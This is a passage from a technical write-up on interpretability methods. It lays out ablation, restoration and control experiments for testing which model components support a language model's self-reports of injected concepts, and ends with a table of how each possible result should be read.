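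One check is to freeze B in an otherwise untouched injected run, which should change nothing. When Gong and colleagues replayed recorded normalisation values in this way, they recovered the original logits to within 0.001. Another check is to remove X and then freeze an unrelated set of the same size as B, which should weaken the report much less than freezing B does.

The experimenter can also reverse the test by leaving X intact and setting B's output to what it was after X was removed. If that output compensates for the loss of X, it should now raise the margin above its normal level. This state is also artificial, but in a different way, so agreement between the two tests would be more convincing than either result alone.

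Shih and colleagues combined ablations, matched controls and restoration to trace a route, though not one for self-reports. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited that state internally and checked whether the next step followed the edit. Under one set of rules, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. Cutting matched connections did not, and restoring the original one brought the effect back. Under another set of rules, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, while four connections together accounted for 68.7%. A self-report could likewise depend on one layer in one model and on a route spread across several components in another.

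### Controls

Runs without an injection show whether an intervention makes the model say "yes" regardless. Giving X its own uninjected output cannot change such a run, but replacing X with an average can, and so can holding B at its value from an injected run. Ferrara combines the detection rate $H$ and the false positive rate $F$ into

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose an ablation raises detection from 40% to 50% and false positives from 2% to 6%. Then $d'$ falls from 1.80 to 1.55, so the model reports more injections but is worse at telling when there is one.

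Random vectors help show whether X responds to the concept vector in particular or to any disruption. Most studies match a random vector to the concept vector by length, but Ferrara argues that a random vector of the same length usually disrupts the computation less. Ferrara adjusted the random vector's strength until it changed the next-token probabilities as much as the concept vector did. The change was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

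Matching the random vector's divergence to the intervention's worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, where the random vector produced 0.231 and the intervention 0.234. In Mistral-7B the random vector overshot, producing 0.080 against the intervention's 0.057. For self-reports, the experimenter should match the divergence on unrelated text, since matching it on the answer would partly match the behaviour under study. If removing X lowers the margin as much after a matched random vector as after a concept vector, X probably carries a general signal of disruption.

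Another control replaces X or B with a wrong set whose removal does the same damage, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers. The experimenter should choose the set on one group of prompts and test it on another. Damage alone does not expose the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the induction heads of GPT-2 small, the answer margin fell by 1.34, far more than when they removed the name movers, yet a known backup then ranked above another head only 36% of the time. If removing B caused as much extra loss after removing a wrong set as after removing X, B would not be a specific backup for X.

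Removing X and B together might also damage the model in general. Gong and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much the model's output changed on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and their documented backups gave a KL divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.09. Removing the name movers and the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest gave 0.47, so some of those heads' large effect on the task probably came from general damage.

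To allow for the bias towards "yes", the experimenter should repeat the removals on unrelated questions with a similar starting margin and count only the difference between the two losses.

Finally, the tests need concepts that were not used to choose X and B. A component chosen for its large effect on some concepts will tend to have a smaller effect on others, because it was selected partly by chance. Zou and colleagues split their 300 concepts into separate groups of 100 for training, validation and testing, and used different candidate words for each group.

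### How certain is a small effect?

B's loss of 1 point does not show that removing B alone has no effect. With 1,000 independent trials per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so B's true effect could easily be 4 points. The excess joint loss of 16 points would have a standard error of about 2.7, so the evidence for it is much stronger. Both standard errors are probably too small, because trials with the same concept tend to give similar results. Resampling whole concepts instead of individual trials can account for this.

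When an effect looks absent, stating how large it could still be is more useful than saying there is none. Ferrara used an equivalence test to put an upper bound of 0.15 percentage points of AUC on the models' advantage over chance. A claim that a layer is idle needs a similar bound on the layer's effect on the logit margin.

### How much the choice of ablation matters

Even a careful experiment measures the effect of one particular kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define it:

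- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace components, connections or whole paths
- what value to use as the replacement
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove the signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they compared all made different combinations of these choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for the task about Mary and John by ablating everything outside it. In the original test, the circuit preserved 87% of the full model's margin for the right name. When they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's margin was larger than the full model's. Scores fell when they used outputs from other sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position instead of only those named in the circuit.

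The scores also varied greatly between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero, because the score divides by that margin. The same problem would affect concepts that a model barely detects, and measuring the loss in logits avoids it.

The replacement value partly determines which task the experiment studies. In a toy model with a known program, Miller and colleagues found that one connection was necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. The connection carried information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so resampling left it in place. In a self-report experiment, zeroing X could likewise remove X's processing of the question, so this protocol uses values from an uninjected run.

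The experimenter should compare replacing X at only the last prompt token with replacing it throughout the prompt. If replacing it throughout causes a much larger loss, attention heads probably bring part of X's signal from earlier tokens.

Some findings depend more than others on the ablation method. Across four replacement methods, removing heads one at a time ranked the known backups in GPT-2 small with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, while conditional co-ablation ranked them with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97. For random replacements, Gong and colleagues drew one value per head and used it both before and after removing the name movers, so that a difference between draws could not be mistaken for an interaction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the same later neurons responded when the experimenters disturbed the core by an unrelated method. An effect of X on self-reports should persist under at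 least one such change of method.

The GPT-2 circuit would also be a good place to try out the whole protocol, because it has known backups. Toy models compiled from programs would be less useful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a method could pass on them without being tested on the problem it is supposed to solve.

### What each result would mean

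The conclusions in the table assume that the losses appear in logits, on held-out concepts, and survive the controls unless a row says otherwise.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removing X lowers the margin, and restoring it in an uninjected run raises it | The report depends partly on X, and X's signal can affect the answer without the rest of the injected signal |
| Removing X lowers the margin, but restoring it does nothing | X contributes, but probably only in combination with other parts of the injected signal |
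| Removing X does little, but restoring it raises the margin | X can carry the signal, but other components can make up for its absence |
| Neither removing nor restoring X does much | X has little effect alone, but it could still have a backup or work as part of a group |
| Removing X and B costs more than the sum, and freezing B after removing X adds to the loss | B compensates for the loss of X by changing its output |
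| Removing X and B costs more than the sum, but freezing B changes nothing | X and B overlap, but B does not respond to the loss of X |
| The joint loss exceeds the sum only in percentages | A threshold, floor or ceiling can explain the excess, so it is not evidence of backup |
| A wrong set matched for damage gives the same excess loss | The interaction is not specific to X and B |
| Unrelated questions show the same loss | X affects yes-or-no answers in general, not detection in particular |
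| X matters only when later components are frozen | X has a route to the answer, but the intact network can compensate for its loss |
| The result changes with the replacement value or token position | The conclusion holds only for the ablation that produced it |
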